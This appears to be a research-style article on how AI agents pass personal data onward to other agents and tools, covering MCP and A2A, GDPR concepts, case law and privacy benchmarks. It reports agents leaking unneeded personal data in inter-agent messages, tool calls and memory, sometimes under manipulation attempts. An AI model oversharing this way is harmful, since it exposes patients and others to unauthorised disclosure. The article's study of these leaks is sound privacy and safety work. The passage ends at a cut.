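# Onward disclosure when one AI agent passes user data to another

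## How agents hand personal data to one another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software along the way. When the task concerns a person, these calls usually include data about that person. To book a taxi, for example, an agent must send the person's address to a system that can find a driver. Onward disclosure occurs when an agent passes a person's data to a further recipient, which may be another agent or an ordinary online service. That recipient may pass the data on again, and each handover is called a hop. Recipients nearer to the party that first collected the data are upstream, and those further away are downstream.

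In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, discusses an agent that arranges an employee's business trip. It concludes that the basic legal analysis is the same whether an office assistant, a travel agency or an agent does the work. However, the handover is less visible when an agent does it. A secretary making the booking by telephone hears what she is disclosing, but the AEPD describes an agent's calls to outside services as partial outputs that are not meant for the user. They can therefore carry personal data without the user or the responsible organisation noticing.

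### Agents, subagents and tools

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The language model plans a step, a surrounding program called the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. This matters for privacy because the model produces only text. Data leaves when the harness sends that text somewhere, and at that point ordinary software can inspect it or hold it back.

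A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as a calendar lookup or a payment. Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to make requests of another. A tool may run on the user's machine or on a server in another country, and calls to either kind can look much alike in the model's output.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and gives the pieces to other agents. A subagent takes on one of those pieces and belongs to the same operator as the orchestrator. It may be a second copy of the orchestrator, running with a separate context (the text available to the model). A third-party agent belongs to a different organisation. Agents are less predictable recipients than plain tools. A tool performs one function and returns a result, while an agent plans its own work and can call recipients that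 the sender never chose.

When one agent delegates to another by message, the message normally contains an instruction and some background, and sometimes a format for the answer. The amount of background varies widely. Reid and colleagues describe customer-facing systems in which a router agent sends each query to a specialist agent along with the full original context. They see this as helpful because it leaves little room for misunderstanding. It also reduces privacy, because the specialist receives everything the customer wrote, relevant or not.

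One agent can pass data to another without sending a message. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write. An orchestrator that saves a patient's file in a shared folder makes it available to every subagent with access to the folder.

### The two common protocols

Many developers wrote custom code for each connection. Two open standards, both hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, now save them much of that work.

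The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. Its current version, 2026-07-28, is named for its release date. By then developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP tool call names a tool and supplies arguments, the values the tool works on. In the sample call in the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), the tool is a search function and its only argument is the word "otters". For a translation tool, the argument would be the text to translate, including anything it reveals about a patient.

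Earlier versions of MCP opened a session between the agent's software and the server. In the July version, each request stands alone and carries the protocol version and the identity of the client software. The tool's name now also appears in a header, so a company's gateway can permit or block a particular tool without opening the body of the request. The arguments remain in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect that a translation tool is in use, but not whether the text includes someone's diagnosis. The new version also lets a server that needs more information reply that it requires input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answers attached. A recipient can therefore request more data halfway through a task.

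Agent2Agent (A2A) is for cases where the other side is an agent too. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects, which appear in a fairly natural order:

1. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that states what the agent does, where to reach it and how to log in.
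2. The client agent reads the card and sends a message. The message has one or more parts (text, a file, a link or structured data) and identifiers that can tie it to a task and a longer conversation. An optional metadata field can hold anything else, in principle including limits on the data's use.
3. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, which moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".
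4. The finished product comes back as an artifact, for instance a document or a booking confirmation.

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle. Agents can work together based on what their cards advertise and what they send each other. They do not have to reveal their reasoning, plans or how their tools work, or give each other access to their memory. This is useful commercially because a taxi company can accept work from a clinic's agent without showing the clinic how its systems operate.

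It also limits what the sender can find out about its data. According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. The client can't see what the remote agent stores or its calls to others. Under the specification, the remote agent determines which messages stay in a task's history. The specification also describes, as an ordinary way of working, a remote agent that uses MCP to call several more tools to finish the job, and each call may pass the data on again. The A2A Project requires agents to comply with data protection law, and it recommends retention policies and a way for users to request deletion. But a client that sees only task states has little means of checking whether the remote agent does any of this.

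Accounts differ on how often such chains occur. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding software, where an orchestrator starts several worker agents in parallel. The Agentic AI Foundation, which is behind A2A, lists more examples. According to its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to integrate. The foundation promotes the protocol and has an incentive to pick its best cases. The two accounts can still both be right, because phone platforms may have started connecting agents before insurers and banks did.

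### Ana's aftercare

Ana is an invented patient who has just had knee surgery. Her record at the clinic contains:

- her name, date of birth, patient number and insurance number
- her home address and phone number
- her language, Portuguese
- the operation and its date
- her medication, which includes a blood thinner
- a note that she needs a wheelchair for six weeks
- an old note about treatment for depression
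- the name and phone number of her daughter, as emergency contact.

A clinic's AI agent arranges a patient's aftercare. It calls the clinic's own scheduling subagent to book physiotherapy, a taxi company's agent to get her there, and a translation API abroad to put her aftercare instructions into Portuguese. The taxi company's agent then calls the agent of a dispatcher, a separate firm that assigns drivers to trips. The clinic's agent has no contact with the dispatcher, and the clinic may never learn that the dispatcher was involved.

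| Recipient | Position in the chain | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling subagent | First hop, inside the clinic | Patient number, type and date of operation, times when Ana is free | Address, medication, old notes, daughter's details |
| Taxi company's agent | First hop, outside the clinic | Name, phone number, pickup address, destination, times, wheelchair access | Operation, medication, date of birth, insurance number, old notes, daughter's details |
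| Translation API | First hop, abroad | Text of the instructions, target language | Name, patient number, address, phone number |
| Dispatcher's agent | Second hop, through the taxi company | Pickup address, destination, times, wheelchair access | Name and phone number, if the taxi company handles contact with Ana |

Even an assistant that kept strictly to the third column would reveal something about Ana's health. A request for a wheelchair-accessible car suggests that she has trouble walking. If the car takes her to a physiotherapy clinic twice a week, a stranger could guess most of her medical situation. The clinic cannot solve this by deleting the field, because Ana needs a car she can board.

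The translator, by contrast, needs the health information, because the instructions describe the operation and the drugs in detail. But the translator doesn't need to know who Ana is, so the assistant can replace her name with a placeholder. The minimum to share depends on the job, and no single list of "sensitive fields" would work for both recipients. If the assistant forwarded its whole context to everyone, the taxi company would have the note about depression and the phone number of Ana's daughter, who was never the clinic's patient.

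Suppose instead that Ana goes home with a discharge letter and an assistant on her own phone, rather than the clinic's, makes the same arrangements. The taxi company, the dispatcher and the translation service are still involved, but the clinic's scheduling agent is now a third-party agent, and the hops start from Ana. Her assistant may hold far more data than the clinic did, since people connect such assistants to their email and calendars. It also operates with fewer checks. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers approve their own use of broad-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, whereas a company would send that use through its risk and compliance staff. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic use. Legal responsibilities can also differ between the two cases, although the taxi company may receive the same message in both.

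### Terms from law and from privacy theory

Lawyers discussing such chains often use four terms from European data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, so it includes Ana's pickup address as well as her diagnosis. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, as the clinic does for Ana's record. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a company that hosts the clinic's records would. Purpose limitation bars an organisation that collects data for a stated purpose from using it in a way incompatible with that purpose.

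These terms classify the parties and limit what they do, but they do not explain why Ana might accept one handover and resent another of the same facts. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, addresses that question. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where the person shared the information. One of the five parameters that describe any flow is the transmission principle, which covers the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment, or because a law requires it.

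| Parameter | Clinic to taxi company | Taxi company to dispatcher | Ana's own assistant to taxi company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | The clinic's assistant | The taxi company's agent | Ana's assistant |
| Recipient | The taxi company's agent | The dispatcher's agent | The taxi company's agent |
| Information type | Contact details, trip details, wheelchair request | Trip details, wheelchair request | Contact details, trip details, wheelchair request |
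| Transmission principle | In confidence, for these rides only | Whatever the taxi company and the dispatcher have agreed | At Ana's request, for these rides only |

Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow objectionable. Most patients would expect a clinic to mention the wheelchair to a taxi company, but they would not expect that fact to reach an advertiser or to stay in the taxi company's files for the next time Ana books a ride to the airport. The theory works better where expectations have had time to settle, as they have between patients and doctors. Few people have a settled view of what their phone's assistant may tell a taxi company's agent, so there will sometimes be no definite norm to apply.

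The transmission principle is the easiest of the five parameters to lose when agents pass data along. The dispatcher's agent receives an address, a time and a request for wheelchair access. The message doesn't show that the clinic shared this data for these rides only, unless someone wrote down the clinic's terms and each sender passed them on.

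## When passing data on counts as a disclosure

An agent makes an onward disclosure when information about a person reaches another recipient through something the agent sends or makes available. The recipient can be a subagent, and the information can be paraphrased or copied. The term applies whether or not the disclosure is appropriate, so it includes necessary and welcome ones. For example, Ana's clinic discloses her address when it books her taxi.

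Four other terms describe related events.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exposure | An agent has the data in its own working text | The clinic's assistant reads Ana's whole record to find her phone number |
| Leak | A disclosure that the rules for the task do not permit | The taxi company's agent receives the note about depression |
| Personal data breach | A security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access | An attacker copies the clinic's agent logs |
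| Legal transfer | The sending of personal data to another country, under the GDPR's rules on such exports | The translation API abroad receives instructions with Ana's name in them |

One event can fall under several of these. If the note about depression reaches the taxi company, that is an onward disclosure, a leak, and probably a personal data breach, since European regulators treat a letter posted to the wrong person as a breach. The translation request is a transfer in the legal sense even if the clinic does everything right.

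The GDPR defines a recipient as a person, company, authority or other body that receives personal data. A subagent is none of these. Onward disclosure includes handovers between two programs that one company runs, so it is wider than disclosure to a GDPR recipient.

### Exposure, leakage and harm

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, distinguishes three levels. Internal exposure is when an agent processes data in its own context, which it often has to do to be useful. Effective leakage is when data crosses a trust boundary without authorisation, for instance into a log or an outside tool. Real harm is when someone unauthorised reads or exploits the data. The benchmark measures leakage as a proxy for the harm that could follow.

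Each test scenario has a vault *V* of sensitive fields and an allowed set *A*, which contains the few fields that the task requires. A leak occurs when a field *v* is in *V* but not in *A*, and some channel has content *c* such that

sim(*v*, *c*) > 0.72.

Here, sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so rewording a field does not stop it from counting as a leak. The channels include the final answer, messages between agents, tool calls, shared memory, logs and saved files. A field may be allowed in one channel and forbidden in another.

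Two specialists, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated every field. A field entered the allowed set only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The median scenario allows 3 of 29 fields.

This standard can be stricter than the law. The GDPR limits data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing, and arranging Ana's aftercare is a broader purpose than sending any single message. The clinic could argue that its scheduling subagent is allowed to see her medication because the physiotherapist will need to know about it. AgentLeak would still flag the message if booking the appointment did not require knowing her medication. El Yagoubi and colleagues say only that such oversharing may breach the GDPR's data minimisation rule, and they consider the legal status of messages between agents an open question.

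They also suggest that, on a strict reading of the US health privacy law HIPAA, messages between agents could be disclosures. That reading is hard to defend when one organisation runs both agents, because HIPAA reserves "disclosure" for information that goes outside the organisation holding it and calls internal sharing a "use". However, HIPAA's requirement to use or share only the minimum necessary information also covers most internal uses, so the clinic could break it without disclosing anything in HIPAA's sense.

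The paper defines a leak inconsistently. Its formula lets agents pass allowed fields to each other, but a table of definitions classes all vault data as unauthorised in internal messages. Under the table's definition, even a patient number that the scheduler needs would count as a leak.

In another respect the benchmark is more lenient than the law. It applies no further checks to a field in the allowed set, whereas the taxi company still has legal duties over Ana's address after receiving it properly.

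### Direct, cumulative and transitive disclosure

A list of allowed fields works best for judging one handover at a time. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) extends contextual integrity to a whole workflow and describes three ways a disclosure can go wrong.

In a direct violation, sharing the data is inappropriate at the moment of handover. For example, the clinic's assistant tells the taxi company that Ana was once treated for depression, which has nothing to do with the ride.

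A cumulative violation comes from combining a new item with what the recipient already has. Suppose the taxi company takes Ana home from an orthopaedic ward and then receives weekly bookings to take her to a blood-testing laboratory. It needs the address each time, and one trip reveals little. But some blood thinners require regular blood tests, so a recent operation followed by weekly tests could reveal a medication that the clinic never mentioned.

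To detect this, Wu and colleagues keep a record *D(v)* of what each recipient *v* has received, and judge every new item in light of it. Sharing the laboratory's address might be acceptable when *D(v)* is empty but not when it contains a month of bookings. However, the record includes only what passed through channels that the system monitors. If Ana booked her own taxis to a psychiatrist last year, the taxi company may still have those bookings, but the clinic has no way of knowing.

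A transitive violation occurs when data is first shared appropriately but then passed on to a recipient that shouldn't have it. The taxi company needs Ana's phone number in case the driver is late, but its agent then forwards the number to the dispatcher, which doesn't need it. Wu and colleagues therefore assess each item along the whole path it is due to take. A fact about Ana may flow along a path *P* only if every handover from *u* to *v* on *P* is appropriate, given *D(v)*. They use the same task graph to block inappropriate flows in advance.

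Their definition covers recipients in the foreseeable workflow, and their system assumes that the plan stays fixed while the agents work. Ana's clinic may not be able to foresee who will receive her data, because the taxi company's agent need not reveal whom it calls. It makes more sense to call a disclosure transitive whenever an acceptable first hop lets data reach an unacceptable recipient later, even one nobody foresaw. The dispatcher has the phone number whether or not the clinic could have foreseen it, though foreseeability does affect how much blame the clinic deserves.

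### Data that arrives without its terms

Reid and colleagues start from a failure they call context leakage, in which data that an agent handles for one party surfaces in its work for another. For example, the clinic's assistant might deal with Ana and the next patient in the same context and put Ana's address in the next patient's taxi booking. One cause they give is that developers train most language models for conversations with a single user, so the models do not reliably keep track of who is allowed to know what. The other is that agents tend to hand over free text, and the receiving agent cannot tell what the sender included deliberately from what it should have removed.

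Reid and colleagues call it a data obligation failure when leaked data crosses to another organisation without the permissions and duties attached to it. Those duties may come from a customer's consent or a contract's confidentiality clause. The clinic cannot undo the handover or control what the taxi company's agent does next.

Their definition requires an initial leak, but a proper handover can lead to the same failure. For example, the dispatcher might receive Ana's pickup address without the clinic's terms. It must still obey data protection law, but it can't keep a specific promise to Ana that nobody told it about. The term is more useful if it covers this case too.

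### Hard cases

Even if the translation API deletes Ana's instructions as soon as it returns the Portuguese text, the clinic has still disclosed them. Under the GDPR, consulting or transmitting data counts as processing even if nobody stores it. Deletion is useful because it shortens the time in which something can go wrong, but the clinic will struggle to verify it. A provider that says it stores nothing may be overlooking its error logs.

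Some tool calls disclose nothing. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a deliberately flawed demonstration in which agents had to check a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. If such a calculator is a function inside the agent's own program and keeps no record, nobody else receives the number, but if it is a web service, the agent has disclosed the number to whoever runs that service.

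Disclosure is harder to define when the recipient has to infer the fact. Suppose the assistant leaves out the operation but asks for a car "with room to keep one leg straight" for trips to physiotherapy. The taxi company can work out roughly what happened, so the information has reached it. A similarity score will catch some rewordings, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code, but a request for legroom does not look much like a record of knee surgery. Nearly every fact about a person supports some guess, so the definition needs a threshold. A reasonable threshold is that the recipient could infer the fact with some confidence from the message and what it already knows. If the request meets that threshold, it discloses the operation, but the disclosure may still be appropriate if Ana cannot ride in an ordinary car.

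A query can itself disclose information. An agent that searches for "ibuprofen with blood thinner after knee surgery" gives the search service three medical facts. The service can link those facts to Ana if the assistant on her phone sends the query through her account, but not if the query comes from the clinic's server, which may send such queries for hundreds of patients.

### Placeholders and the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*

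The clinic can also replace Ana's name with a placeholder and keep the key to itself. This is a form of pseudonymisation, and the EU's highest court ruled on its effect in September 2025.

The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the collapse, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the SRB had not named Deloitte as a recipient. Some of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision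 in 2023, but the Court of Justice set aside the annulment and sent the case back.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the controller from identifying the person, the person is not identifiable for those others. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* summarises the question for a recipient as whether it can reasonably identify the person.

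For the duty to inform, however, the Court assessed identifiability from the controller's point of view at the time of collection, because that duty belongs to the relationship between the controller and the person. The SRB therefore had to tell people about the recipient, whether or not the comments were personal data once Deloitte held them. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, with no need to examine its content or effects.

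The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically. The reasoning should therefore carry over to Ana's clinic. If the translation company has no reasonable means of identifying the patient, the instructions are not personal data for that company. They remain personal data for the clinic, and when it collects Ana's data, it must tell her who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient.

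A placeholder does not guarantee this result. The instructions may mention a surgeon, a date and a small town, and the translation company may hold an earlier letter with Ana's name on it. If the company passes the text to another firm that can identify her, the text is personal data for that firm. Passing on text with a placeholder should still count as an onward disclosure, because the sender's duties continue and a later recipient may be able to link the text back to Ana.

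In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly opposed the change. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they thought it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

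The member states agreed with the regulators. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament still had no position on 25 October, and negotiations cannot begin without one. The GDPR's definition, as the Court interprets it, therefore still applies.

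### Sharing among one operator's agents

People disagree most about whether passing data to a subagent counts as a disclosure. If the clinic's assistant sends Ana's full record to the clinic's own scheduler, one can argue that there is no privacy problem, because the same organisation is responsible for both programs and no outsider has learned anything. The two agents may even be copies of one model.

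AgentLeak's scheme is open to a related objection, that an engineering choice should not turn acceptable processing into a violation. When a single agent reads the whole record, the benchmark counts only internal exposure, but if a developer splits the same work between two agents and one forwards the record to the other, it counts a leak.

El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by appealing to data minimisation and security. Organisations have to limit internal access as well as external sharing, which is why a clinic's receptionist should not browse psychiatric notes. Splitting work between agents also copies the data into the message, the second agent's memory and the logs. An attacker then has more places to look, and may only need to trick one agent into delegating sensitive data to another. The data may also leave the organisation, because many companies rent their models from an outside provider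 and text sent to a subagent may pass through that provider's servers.

These are good reasons to count internal handovers as onward disclosures, but not every unnecessary field is a breach. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that an organisation might tolerate some oversharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs, partly because filtering internal messages made their test agents finish fewer tasks. If the scheduler receives the note about depression, the clinic has a data minimisation problem to fix. It may also have a breach to report if the scheduler then copies the note into a calendar invitation to an outside physiotherapist.

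## How much agents tell each other, and why

In tests with invented personal data, agents regularly pass on more than their tasks require. It is hard to say how much more, because published rates range from about 1% to 96%. The rates vary partly because the models differ and partly because some researchers count the tasks in which anything leaked, while others count the share of facts that leaked.

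### Leaks that the final answer does not show

El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare systems in which several agents work together. In one case, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. The scheduling agent's appointment confirmation was harmless, so a reviewer who read only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

Their benchmark, AgentLeak, measures how often this happens across 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They kept 4,979 traces, each covering both runs. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are now a historical baseline.

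| Where the data appeared | Runs with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Final outputs leaked less with two agents, possibly because the coordinator's instructions were more structured. But in 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak even though the final output did not. In healthcare, the figure was 62.4%.

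The 68.8% depends heavily on the benchmark's strict allowed set, which leaves 26 forbidden fields in a typical scenario. A run counts as a leak if even one of them appears. If each of the 26 had an independent 4.4% chance of appearing, about 69% of runs would leak. Real leaks probably come in clusters, as when an agent forwards a whole record, so 4.4% is not an estimate of the true rate per field. But the calculation shows that a high share of runs can leak even when messages omit most of the record. El Yagoubi and colleagues logged only whether each channel leaked, so a stray phone number and a full medical history count the same. A more generous allowed set would lower the rate, which also depends on which of the paper's two definitions of a leak the scoring followed.

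Half of the scenarios included an attempt to manipulate the agents, but El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages also leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one. This contradicts their suggestion that the attacks explain why the 68.8% leak rate is about twice the 28–35% they found in a smaller test without attacks. The gap between the two tests remains unexplained.

In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent sensitive data to external tools without filtering it in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

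### Results from newer models

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace tasks. Each task has decision rules that determine which facts matter. For example, to decide where a hospital patient should go next, a coordinator needs to know whether the patient is stable, can walk unaided and has support at home. Every task can be solved without revealing anything inappropriate, and all the agents were told to put privacy first.

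The researchers compared three arrangements. A single agent holding everyone's data passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. When each employee had a separate agent and all messages went through a coordinator, the average was 26.4%. When the employees' agents contacted each other directly, it fell to 19.0%. These figures count a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs.

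When agents had direct contact, the share of inappropriate facts they leaked ranged from 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.5% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5, leaked 19.7%. Newer models can therefore do much better, but even the best leaked roughly a tenth despite a strong privacy instruction.

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between two agents with different users. Each agent's memory held an average of 147 facts about its user, and the first agent pursued a task such as negotiating with a landlord. The researchers ran 4,410 combinations of users and tasks on seven open-weight models, all fairly small by current standards. Over six turns, the models leaked about 1% to 4% of the facts that did not belong in the conversation. The rates look low partly because most of the 147 facts have little to do with any one conversation. The models also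 shared less than half of the facts that the tasks required.

Most of the leakage occurred in the first one or two turns, so the opening message deserves the most scrutiny. Sharma and colleagues tested three models in both one-turn and six-turn conversations. The length made a clear difference for only one model, whose leakage rose from about 1.6% in one turn to 4.9% in six. Which model the receiving agent used hardly mattered.

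AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests single agents that work across applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. The recipients are mostly people, but the agent faces the same choice about what to include. The researchers ran 936 tasks on 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that runs the model as an agent. The table shows six of these combinations.

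| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

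These rates are high by design. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks so that oversharing would seem helpful, and they kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves, although filtering tasks this way could disadvantage related OpenAI models. The last column matters for jobs that an agent repeats. For example, an assistant that books Ana's taxi twice a week for six weeks has twelve chances to share too much.

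*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports a joint test from June 2026 by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The test covers 12 routine tasks without any attack. In one task, which resembles the clinic's position, an agent relays a customer's request to two outside partners. One partner must not see the customer's identity, and the other must not see the contract terms. As in AgentCIScope, the recipients are people and message channels.

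Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. The agents usually met most of the individual safety criteria, but a run counted as fully safe only if it met all of them.

Baek and colleagues take the variation between the two institutes as a sign that such results are hard to reproduce. The institutes agreed fairly well on data handling, though. Their shares of fully safe runs for a given model and set of tasks never differed by more than 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap in the combined score, 58.3% against 35.0% for the same model, came almost entirely from differences in correctness.

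### Which facts slip through

Current agents seem to recognise data that is sensitive in any setting, but they have more trouble with ordinary facts that shouldn't be shared in a particular setting. Baek and colleagues found that agents handled passwords and API keys well but made mistakes when the right choice depended on context, such as when turning internal support tickets into a public help page. Guo and colleagues found average leak rates of 17.1% for credit card information and 29.4% for US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences.

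Gupta and colleagues sorted the inappropriate facts into three types. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task and 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason someone is unavailable at ten o'clock. It passed on 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant to the decision but had no bearing on it under the rules.

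On this evidence, the clinic's assistant is unlikely to tell the taxi company about Ana's old treatment for depression. It is much more likely to explain that she needs a wheelchair-accessible car *because* she has just had knee surgery. A filter that searches for mental illness diagnoses would miss the mention of surgery.

### From invented scenarios to real deployments

The tests differ in what they count, so their headline figures cannot go on a single scale.

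| Test | Handover | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak | Coordinator to second agent | Runs with any forbidden field in a message | 68.8% |
| PiSAs | Between colleagues' agents, in direct contact | Inappropriate facts passed on in any of three runs | 19.0% on average |
| Loose Lips | Between two users' agents | Inappropriate facts revealed over six turns | About 1–4% |
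| AgentCIScope | One agent to people and applications | Tasks with any protected fact leaked | 32.5–94.4% |
| Singapore–Korea test | One agent to people and channels | Runs both fully correct and fully safe | 15.0–58.3% |

None of these tests shows how often deployed agents overshare. The researchers had to put sensitive facts within the agent's reach, usually next to useful ones, or they would have had nothing to measure. A real clinic might configure its database so that the booking assistant never receives the old notes, which would make the true rate lower than the tests suggest. Or it might use the assistant for years with a far larger and messier record than any in these tests, which could make the rate higher.

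The tests also never follow a person's data from one organisation to a second and then a third, so they don't measure transitive disclosure, such as Ana's phone number reaching the dispatcher. They are better suited to comparing models and designs under equal conditions.

Language models did most of the scoring, which adds two sources of error. First, a judge can be wrong about whether a message contains a fact. This seems manageable, because an expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks sampled from AgentLeak, and in AgentCIScope the judge agreed with a human on 46 of 50 tasks. Second, it is harder to settle whether the fact was inappropriate to share, because someone has to decide that in advance. In PiSAs, human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels that marked a fact as appropriate or inappropriate for the task. When the best models leak about 10% of inappropriate facts and people dispute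 over 13% of the labels, some of the "leaks" may be disclosures that reasonable people would accept. For example, in checks by Guo and colleagues, the annotator thought it fine to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences, the category with the highest leak rate in their benchmark.

### Whether it matters that the recipient is an agent

Developers train models to protect personal data largely through conversations with people. If the resulting caution depends on the listener being human, a model might disclose more to another agent. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), who also produced AgentLeak, tested this idea in *The Interlocutor Effect*. They gave four models from 2024 a private record, a data policy and a request for information. One sentence in the prompt described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an automated agent. The model had to reply in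 either plain text or JSON, a format with labelled fields that software can read easily. The researchers collected 3,464 responses across 222 scenarios and measured how many leaked personal data.

| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In plain text, calling the recipient an agent raised leakage by 11.5 percentage points. In JSON, the difference was 0.6 points before rounding. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that a fixed structure prompts the model to filter what it includes. If so, a clinic would do better to send the taxi company a form with set fields than a paragraph of text. But JSON did not make replies to humans noticeably safer, so it is at most a partial remedy.

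The rates are so high because the scenarios press the model for personal data, some with adversarial wording. In a separate check with non-adversarial requests, the models leaked 12% of the time. The researchers give no matching figure for agent recipients for those requests, so the 11.5-point difference may not hold in routine work. The experiment also only mentioned a second agent in a sentence, without including one.

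A follow-up test on GPT-4o weakens the explanation further. The researchers added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data pipeline. Across 100 scenarios, the model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the user and the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not (p = 0.259). GPT-4o may therefore have disclosed more because the setting sounded technical, regardless of whether the recipient was a human or an agent.

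The effect of "up to 23 percentage points" reported in the abstract comes from Llama 3.3 70B, whose leakage in plain text rose from 68.0% to 91.0%. Yet the evidence for an effect is weakest for this model, since the researchers found no significant effect when they ran the controlled comparison on it (p = 0.558).

El Yagoubi and colleagues also propose a mechanism, as a hypothesis for later work. Some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, might support privacy when the model addresses a human and become less active when it addresses an agent. In a pilot on a smaller Llama model, switching off one such head led the model to reveal a social security number. The tests of newer models described above do not vary the recipient's identity in this way, so whether current models treat agents differently remains open.

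### Full contexts, eager models and local norms

The better-supported explanations do not depend on who receives the message. One is how developers connect agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues observe that coordinating agents tend to exchange the full context of a task, and that the four frameworks they examined had no built-in way to filter messages between agents. They attribute the leaks largely to this architecture.

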